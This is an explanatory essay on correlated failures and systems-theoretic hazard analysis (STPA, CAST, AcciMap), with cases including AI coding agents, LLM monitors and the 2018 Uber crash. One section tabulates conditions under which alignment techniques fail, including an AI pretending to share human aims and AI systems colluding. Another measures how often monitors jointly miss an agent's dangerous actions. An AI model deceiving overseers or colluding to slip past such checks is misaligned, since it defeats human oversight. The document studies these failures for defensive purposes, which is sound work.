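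About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones appeared at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, a company that tests and repairs each safeguard separately could end up with fewer failures but a higher β.

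Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, without calling it useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding-agent systems and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed on the same test 429 times, against about 115 predicted.

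That is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with about ten times in 1986. The ratio depends heavily on which programs the researchers pool, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI programmers are more independent than students. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as predicted. The most widespread fault was again geometrical. Many programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although this one looks more like a gap in the programmers' knowledge of geometry.

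Voting still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million tests, compared with 387 for single programs. More than half of that 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs in its group would outvote it. The worst groups failed 419 times, because the wrong answer wins the vote when two of the three programs make the same mistake.

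Nogueira and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 12 models, five programming languages and 224 problems of the kind set in programming contests. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows, where a backup is most useful. The study left out very easy and very hard problems, and most of its models were small or already old, so the 44% may not apply to other tasks. In both studies, however, failures clustered, and voting helped less than it would have if failures were independent.

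### Errors shared across models

Similar overlaps appear when models answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If a company upgrades both its agent and its screening model, each may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be the same.

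Copies of a single model overlap most. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran separately on the same model. The effective number of independent forecasters among ten such agents is:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Asking ten copies of a model to check a delete command would probably be just as disappointing. Agents that influence one another can also pass on errors, in addition to any they already have in common.

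### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

Two safeguards can fail together even if they have nothing in common except the cases they face. In this example, each check misses 5% of wrong commands in routine work and 55% in data migrations, and the two fail independently within each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Share of wrong commands | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
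| Migrations | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 1%, but the checks miss 3.25% of cases together. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance, which measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together. Ghanem takes this explanation from Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who showed in 1985 that it applies to independently written programs.

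If the analyst didn't know which commands came from migrations, these results would look just like a common cause inside the checks. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how hard it is to tell the two apart in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed leaderboard data used by Kim and colleagues, this time allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

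That seems to favour shared difficulty, but Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement disappeared, since any question that all of these models got wrong counted as hard. It returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough notion of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that models make the same mistakes, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

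Why both models miss the same commands hardly matters for estimating risk, as long as the tests resemble the real work. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. The reason does matter when the company decides what to fix. If migrations are hard for everyone, a screening model from a new vendor will miss the same commands, and the company would do better to split migrations into smaller steps. If the two models share a blind spot, a different kind of check may catch what they miss. The company can find out which explanation is right by giving the jointly missed commands to an experienced engineer or a rule-based check. If either catches a command easily, that command was not hard for everyone.

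### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai apply this question to methods of making AI systems do what people intend. They consider seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
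- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined results.

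They then ask which techniques could fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| The AI generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| The AI pretends to share human aims from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
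| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification; unclear for debate |

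Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to today's methods, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. A developer who counts them as three separate layers may get little more protection than one layer would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

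The table can't be used to estimate β, because it records conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing, and two techniques might still fail at different moments under the same condition. The entries are based on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They are also more pessimistic in places in their text than in the table. For instance, they write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table. The table is most useful as a list of conditions to test when a developer claims that several techniques back each other up.

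### How far diversity helps

Superficial differences between programs do little to stop them failing together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the students' faults further and concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent the shared ones. The AI results are similar. When Nogueira and colleagues took all five programs from one model, voting achieved 24% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and mixing models raised this to 44%. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, while varying the prompt made almost no difference.

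Using a different kind of check can reduce shared misses much more. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often pairs of checks missed the same dangerous action by an AI agent. Two model-based checks each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.46 for this pair. When a rule-based check was paired with a model-based one, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. That was only seven cases out of 560, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, but even 2.6% is half the rate for the two model-based checks.

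Two checks can miss fewer errors together than they would if they failed independently, provided each is strong where the other is weak. In the migration example, suppose the company replaces one check with another that misses 10.5% of wrong commands in routine work but only 5.5% in migrations. The new check's average miss rate is still 10%, so comparing averages would show no reason to switch, but the two checks together now miss about 0.8% of wrong commands instead of 3.25%.

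None of this protects the mislabelled database. The agent, the access rule and the reviewer are already very different, since one is a model, one is ordinary software and one is a person, but all three rely on the label. The company needs a safeguard that uses other information, such as a rule that blocks the deletion of any database that customers have used in the past hour. The analyst should then find out where that rule gets its figures, because a monitoring system that skips databases labelled as test copies would show no customers using this one.

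## Finding causes when no component has failed

When the wrong label led to the deletion of the customer database, the agent, the access rule and the reviewer all worked as intended. The main criticism of fault trees, bow ties and the Swiss cheese model is that an analyst who looks for failed parts can miss the cause of accidents like this, in which every part meets its specification.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contains real examples of problems that arose without a component failing. In one, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device, the cars and the ferries all worked, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had removed them.

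The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 for a similar reason. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The dispute is partly about words, because one could say that the requirements failed. An analyst can write "requirement missing" in a fault tree like any other basic event. But a team that lists the parts and considers how each could break will not find a requirement that nobody wrote.

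According to Leveson and Thomas, studying parts separately works only if each part operates independently and behaves the same alone as in the whole system, there are no feedback loops, and interactions can be studied in pairs. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems. The database company's reviewer doesn't fit them, because someone who catches nearly every wrong command in a quiet test may miss a fifth of them when 200 requests arrive each day.

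### Complexity, drift and control

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two features of a system make accidents of this kind unavoidable in the long run. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. The other is tight coupling, where one event triggers the next so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, uses these two features to separate system accidents from component failure accidents, and says that computers make the problem worse.

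Perrow's theory is pessimistic about systems with both features, because more safeguards may only add more interactions. The remaining options are to simplify the system, loosen it or give it up. Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but reject the common view that disasters result from interactions nobody could have foreseen. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger, but the organisation didn't act on it. If many accidents are like that, better communication could prevent some of them without simplifying the system.

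In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can gradually get into this position. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both push everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. The organisation can cross that boundary without anyone deciding to, because each step saves some money or effort, nothing bad happens, and the new practice becomes the starting point for the next saving.

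Suppose the database company once had four reviewers, who each handled 50 requests a day and approved 5% of wrong commands. It cut them to two, who approved 10%, and then to the one it has now, who approves 20%. According to the fault tree, deletions rose from 0.75 to 1.5 and then to 3 a year. But the chance of a quarter without a deletion was 83% at first, 69% after the first cut and still 47% after the second. A manager who checked the results every quarter could easily have concluded that both cuts were safe.

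Kroll and colleagues give a real case of commercial pressure. Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem for its 737 MAX and told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX, but nobody explained these differences to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

Leveson's *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* takes a third approach, based on systems theory. Its Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a control problem. In this model, accidents happen because the controls on a system don't keep its behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed. A controller can be a program, a person, a team or a regulator. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) lists four things that every controller needs: a goal, a way to act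 on the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The reviewer who approved the deletion of the mislabelled database had a goal and could refuse, but could observe only the label.

Falzone and Sloss also describe a 2021 outage at Google that shows how Leveson's approach differs from Perrow's. A program called the quota rightsizer lowers an internal service's quota of computing capacity if the service consistently uses less than its quota. The rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and calculated a much smaller quota. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

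The wrong usage figure was an ordinary fault that a fault tree could show. The missing notification is harder to find because no component had the job of sending one. The delay had loosened the coupling, as Perrow would recommend, but it was useless without feedback to the engineers. An investigator using Leveson's model would examine that feedback. Using Rasmussen's, they would ask whether pressure to save capacity had made the quotas steadily tighter, which the article doesn't discuss.

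Falzone and Sloss then say that most accidents in complex systems come from parts that all work as designed. They give no count to support this, and their own example includes a faulty measurement.

### STPA before an accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's model before anything has gone wrong. It has four steps, which the database company could follow like this.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The company's fault tree and bow tie covered permanent data loss and hours without service. A fresh list might add breaking the law by keeping data the company has to delete. The hazards are states of the whole system, such as "a delete command can reach data that customers still need". A system can stay in such a state for weeks before an accident, as Google's did, which gives people time to notice and correct it.

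The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. The operations manager sets the reviewer's workload, and the engineers set the access rule. The reviewer and the access rule restrict the agent, which acts on the database. The feedback includes the agent's plan, the database's label and the log of deletions. The drawing can expose missing feedback. For example, if the operations manager gets no feedback on how long the reviewer spends on each request, the manager can't know that 200 a day is too many.

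In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. In STPA, these are called unsafe control actions. The table lists them for the reviewer's approval of a delete command.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that is needed | The reviewer doesn't approve the deletion of a former customer's records, which the law requires |
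| The controller gives a wrong or inadequate command | The reviewer approves the deletion of a database that customers are using |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The reviewer approves the plan before the agent has finished changing it |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | An approval from March still works in June, after customers have started using the database again |

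The company's fault tree could not include the missing approval, because the tree's top event is a deletion. The lasting approval would also be easy to miss in a tree, because the reviewer made the right decision in March.

The fourth step is to work out scenarios, or ways in which the hazard could actually come about. Falzone and Sloss use four basic types. For the deletion of a database that customers are using, they might be:

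- The controller behaves wrongly: the reviewer approves the command without reading it.
- The controller gets wrong feedback, or none: the reviewer sees a label that says "test copy".
- The command doesn't arrive: the reviewer withdraws an approval, but the message gets lost.
- The controlled process behaves wrongly: the server also deletes tables that the reviewer had not approved for deletion.

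Each scenario leads to a requirement. For instance, approvals might have to expire after an hour, and the reviewer's screen might have to show recent customer activity next to the label.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, applies the same scheme to the Mars lander. The unsafe control action was the command to shut down the engines in the air. The computer gave it because its process model, the controller's internal picture of the situation, wrongly showed the lander on the ground. Misleading feedback from the legs had caused this error. The example describes the accident clearly, but Thomas knew how the mission had ended, so it can't show that STPA would have predicted the accident.

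### Google's results with STPA

Two Google engineers piloted STPA part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes Google's conclusion that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the engineers had done it at the outset. Google has since used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Sloss report that an analysis takes engineer-weeks, and that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios in time for Google to reduce the risk before an outage.

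Some of the findings come from very small diagrams. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus shows a control structure with only four boxes, compared with 10 to 15 in a typical Google control structure. The analysts immediately noticed that one controller wasn't getting the feedback it needed for its decisions. Holthaus says most developers design the command path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path.

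These results are encouraging, but they come from people who run or promote the programme, and the pilot's figure may be partly due to hindsight. The accounts also don't show what the same engineers would have found in five months with fault trees, or how many of the hundreds of scenarios would ever have occurred.

Leveson and Thomas make a much larger claim, that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA themselves, and their handbook cites only presentations at MIT's workshops on the method as evidence. STPA is probably better at finding missing feedback, but the claim that it finds everything a fault tree does is more doubtful.

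### CAST after an accident

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the matching method for use after an accident. The investigator draws the control structure as it was at the time, then examines each controller. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to record for each: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in its mental model (its mistaken beliefs about the system). The investigator then looks for causes that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and proposes improvements.

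In March 2026 at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large online services running, the Google engineer Ruben Barroso compared CAST with an ordinary root-cause analysis. Both analyses covered the same incident, in which Google Maps showed some American cities under odd names, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The name is correct in a census table but confusing on a map, because "balance" is the US Census Bureau's term for what remains of a merged city and county after it subtracts the towns that kept their own governments.

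*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) describes how the Census dataset became available, passed Google's evaluation and went live. Users then reported the odd names, staff corrected some by hand, and engineers eventually rolled back the dataset.

The root-cause analysis found two causes. The evaluation tool couldn't detect wrong city names, and the import policy had no rule for choosing which states to check, so the specialists chose a few ad hoc. They apparently checked four states and found nothing wrong, while six others contained misnamed cities. Four states picked at random out of 50 would miss all six affected ones 59% of the time. The specialists would have had to check 19 states to bring that chance below 5%.

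The two causes led to seven actions, including automatic checks for naming problems, a warning for characters such as brackets and colons, a block on publishing large datasets with bad names, and a check of prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville.

Barroso doesn't dispute these causes, but he thinks a chain of events explains an incident poorly. It implies that breaking one link would have prevented the incident. But even if the specialists had found the bad states, managers might have overruled the failed evaluation and published the data anyway. The choice of links is also subjective. An investigator could include or leave out the fact that a specialist in New York lacks the expertise to evaluate Washington State. Barroso argues that investigators tend to settle on causes that are familiar, simple, fixable or politically acceptable. Missing feedback and a weak safety culture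 also have no obvious place in the chain, because they are not events.

His CAST analysis covers two teams:

| | Dataset import team | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the incident | Didn't update the import policy to detect problems limited to certain places | Took a long time to roll back the dataset |
| Mistaken belief | The policy could detect any problem in the Census data | The dataset didn't need a rollback |
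| Circumstances | Earlier datasets were uniformly distributed, and the team had never imported Census data with cities before | Nobody was sure how big the problem was, and responsibility was split between the two teams |

Barroso also found a cause that affected the whole structure. Datasets had grown over the years, which weakened the evaluation, the evaluation tool and the incident response. Rasmussen would probably have recognised this as drift, although growth caused it rather than cost-cutting.

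The slow rollback is CAST's clearest addition. The two root causes explain why Google published the names, but not why they stayed on the map for so long. The import team's belief that problems would be evenly spread also matters, because automatic name checks will catch the next "(balance)" but not a dataset with misplaced roads in six states. A team that knows its policy depends on that belief can look for other datasets where problems are concentrated.

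Barroso's closing comparison is less fair to the root-cause analysis. He describes root-cause analysis as purely technical and says it treats symptoms, but in this case the second cause it identified was a gap in a policy, and one of its actions was to set up a team to review important datasets. The slides list the seven actions from the root-cause analysis but no specific actions from CAST, so the comparison covers only the explanations, not the repairs. CAST also had the advantage of coming second, and another careful look with any method might have found the slow rollback.

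### Causes by level on an AcciMap

Rasmussen's work led to a method called the AcciMap. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019), a review of accident research, traces the method to his 1997 paper and a 2000 paper he wrote with Inge Svedung. The review lists the AcciMap as one of four widely used systems methods. The others are STAMP/CAST, HFACS, and Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how normal variations in work combine.

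An AcciMap has six levels, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. The analyst places each cause at the level where it arose and draws arrows from causes to their effects, within a level or across levels. A cause doesn't have to be a mistake. Barroso didn't draw an AcciMap, but his findings would fit into one like this:

| Level | The misnamed cities |
|---|---|
| Government | The Census Bureau publishes place names that include "(balance)" |
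| Regulators and associations | No known cause |
| Company management | No known cause |
| Technical and operational management | The import policy has no sampling strategy; two teams share responsibility for the response |
| Events and people's actions | Specialists miss the affected states; Google publishes the data; engineers are slow to roll it back |
| Equipment and surroundings | The evaluation tool can't detect wrong names; datasets keep growing |

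One arrow would run from the missing sampling strategy to the specialists' choice of states, and another from the shared responsibility to the slow rollback. Two levels stay empty because Barroso presents no evidence about them. An investigator could interview senior managers about budgets and deadlines, but shouldn't fill the empty levels with guesses.

An AcciMap is quicker to draw than a control structure, and easier to show to a regulator because the reader doesn't need to know terms such as "controller" and "feedback". But while it prompts the analyst to consider each level of the system, it doesn't prompt them to ask what the people involved believed. Someone who drew only the AcciMap could easily record that engineers were slow without finding out that they thought a rollback was unnecessary.

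### Adapting STPA to AI development

STPA developed in fields such as aviation, where people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. They agree much less about the harms of AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The three systems and the sources of information were:

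- A linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Rismani met the developer and a data scientist, and relied mainly on a published paper.
- A system in Canada that learns by trial and error to adjust insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. Rismani held monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months.
- Text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards. Rismani interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

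Rismani carried out all three analyses, which produced nine control diagrams. She checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Her co-authors reviewed the results, and graduate students tried out the guideline.

STPA's four steps carried over to AI with some changes. Besides injury and damage, the list of losses had to include harms such as the loss of a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity. Drawing the system boundary around the development and use of a model worked better than drawing it around the model itself, because developers control the data and the design but have limited control over what the model learns. PHASE also adds scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a model does before the safeguards are adjusted.

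PHASE changes the control diagram so that the same component can have different roles in different diagrams. A sepsis alert is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model is in effect controlling them, however it is documented.

The sepsis example also shows that testing the model alone would miss problems in how doctors use it. The alert could be acceptably accurate and still contribute to a baby's death because a doctor trusts it too much or misunderstands it. Other scenarios involved missing feedback between teams. Model developers often use data that another group collected earlier and have no way to tell that group about problems.

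The study shows that a researcher with good access to developers can apply STPA to quite different AI systems. Nobody analysed the same systems with a fault tree or checked later whether the predicted harms occurred, so the study doesn't show that PHASE works better than another method. None of the three cases involved an AI agent that runs commands on a company's servers, though Rismani and colleagues think mapping who controls what would be useful for such agents.

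*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) covers systems that change their own behaviour while running. Its analysis includes the part of the system that makes the changes, because that part can cause a hazard too. It also distinguishes changes that engineers have shown in advance to be safe from changes that the system has to assess as it runs. If the database company's software could switch between two tested models, engineers could approve both beforehand, but they couldn't approve every version of the agent's instructions if the software could rewrite them. Diemert and Weber tried their method on three systems from published research, so it still needs a test on a system in real use.

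Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for frontier AI and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

### Organisational causes in a fault tree

Defenders of fault trees can reply that an analyst can add organisational causes. Under "the reviewer approves the command", the company's analyst could write "the reviewer has too many requests", and under that "the company cut the number of reviewers". The Mars lander's failure would fit as a command fault, and so would most of Google's quota outage. Leveson and Thomas go too far when they write that breaking a system into parts "cannot identify" such causes.

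The defence is right about what a tree can contain, but organisational causes fit awkwardly. The staff cuts happened once, not with some probability in each task, and they raised the reviewer's error rate from 5% to 20%. The analyst can recalculate the tree with a new value for R, but then the cause appears in a note beside the diagram, not in it. The cuts may also have left nobody to check the access rule, which would change A as well. If the lack of accidents then encourages further cuts, the causes form a loop, which an ordinary tree can't show.

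The analyst also has to think of these causes. An analyst using STPA finds "the company gives the reviewer too many requests" when they reach the operations manager's box, but a fault tree has no such box.

### Objections to the systems methods

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, which is a problem for a company that has 100 scenarios and money to fix ten. Mylius replies that data on frontier AI risks are sparse and that expert judgement may be the best available guide to events with no precedent. Leveson and Thomas go further and say that software and people don't fail randomly, so probabilities don't apply to them. That is too strong, because the database company can measure how often its agent misreads instructions, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. The case against probabilities is stronger for a scenario that has never happened. Mylius suggests concentrating on the losses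 that matter most, which shortens the list but gives no way to tell a weekly problem from one that might occur once in a century.

Google's figure of engineer-weeks per analysis also counts against the criticism that STPA takes too much work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis that took even less, of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and a programme owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 hours of work in total. They called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

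Learning STPA probably takes more effort than applying it. Holthaus reports that a two-day workshop at Google was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. Google is now trying short videos with homework. A company without an experienced analyst should expect its first analysis to take much longer than Google's figures.

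The result also depends on the analyst, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to decide what counts as a loss, where the system ends and which people to include, and a careless analyst can leave out the awkward ones. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, admitted that people had applied STPA without a formal structure. He has since developed one for the last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) aims to help newcomers who get stuck and give reviewers a way to find gaps.

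Rismani and colleagues recommend having several different analysts do the work and comparing their lists. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios everyone missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios, so it may have found about two-thirds of all scenarios, which would put the total at about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are still missing. If the teams tend to miss the same scenarios, the true number will be higher.

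A control structure puts controllers above the things they control, but some organisations don't work like that. At Google, engineering and the dataset import team were equals who shared responsibility for the incident response, and that was part of the problem. Rismani and colleagues concede that commands and feedback poorly represent joint decisions and colleagues' influence on each other. They handle changing roles by drawing a separate diagram for each situation, which works for a sepsis alert with two possible roles but gets harder as the number of roles grows. If the analyst can't say who is in charge, the report should record that as a finding, because inventing a hierarchy would hide it.

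The last objection is that people can mistake a finished analysis for a safe system. This applies to every method of analysis, but it may apply especially to thorough ones. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often carry out risk management as an end in itself, so that it no longer reduces the risk. A company that has filled in every cell of an STPA table has a document that looks complete, even if nobody has changed the software.

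Mylius draws on the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, to reply that the analysis should stay focused on action. STPA helps with this to some extent, because each scenario can be traced to a particular command and a particular loss. The company's analyst could put a name and a date next to each requirement, such as the one that approvals expire after an hour. Six months later, someone could try an old approval to see whether the software still accepts it.

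## One fatal crash analysed by each method

Barroso compared two analyses of the same incident. A fatal crash in 2018 allows a wider comparison, because researchers analysed it with a fault tree, two bow ties, HFACS, an AcciMap and CAST, and official investigators later published a detailed account.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did in the seconds before the impact.

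### The last 5.6 seconds

The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown"; the software predicts that the object will stay still or continue along the next lane |
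| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The object is unknown again and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The object is a bicycle again and fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

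The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so Herzberg became a new object that didn't seem to be moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

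Uber had also programmed the car to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, in case the danger was a false alarm or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator during that second. Afterwards it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision.

The one-second wait probably mattered less than the late recognition. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, and the software limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation with those limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more if it had started braking at once. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped in a little over 40 metres.

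### The operator, Uber and Arizona

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The NTSB attributes the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

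Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

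Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Arizona didn't require developers to apply for permission to test a car with an operator inside.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities and Uber, although putting the operator first could suggest that better operators are the main remedy.

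### Five diagrams of one crash

Stanton applied eight methods to the crash to choose one for investigating road collisions in Britain. He did the study for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, and published it in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's final report. He relied on a short preliminary report and news articles.

Stanton's fault tree has three branches: Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, the emergency braking didn't activate, and the operator intervened too late. These lead down to ten basic events, including a small, unlit "no crossing" sign and the operator's complacency about the automation. Stanton used only AND gates because he was describing an event that had already happened.

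A tree with only AND gates has one minimal cut set, which here contains all ten events, so preventing any one of them should have prevented the crash. That is plausible for the disabled braking but much less so for the sign, since Herzberg might have crossed there anyway. Stanton's gates mean only that each event contributed, whereas AND gates normally mean that every event was necessary.

Without OR gates, an investigator also has nowhere in the tree to record explanations that turned out to be wrong. The NTSB eventually ruled out fatigue, operator impairment and mechanical faults in the car, but a reader of Stanton's tree can't tell whether anyone had considered mechanical faults.

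The bow tie puts "failure to detect pedestrian" in the centre. Its six threats include the unlit street, the operator's phone and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. Under CCPS and EI's rules, several entries are in the wrong place. Switching off the braking disables a barrier, so it isn't a threat. The defences include drink- and drug-driving laws and police vigilance, none of which can stop a car. Uber's detection system appears on the right, as a way to recover from a failure to detect. Some of the bow tie's apparent weaknesses in this comparison may therefore come from how the analysts drew it.

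The HFACS table lists the operator's phone use and Herzberg's choice of crossing point as unsafe acts. The software's misclassification appears one level up, as part of the "technological environment". The only entry at the organisational level is that Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its test programme. The table stops there because HFACS has no level for governments or regulators.

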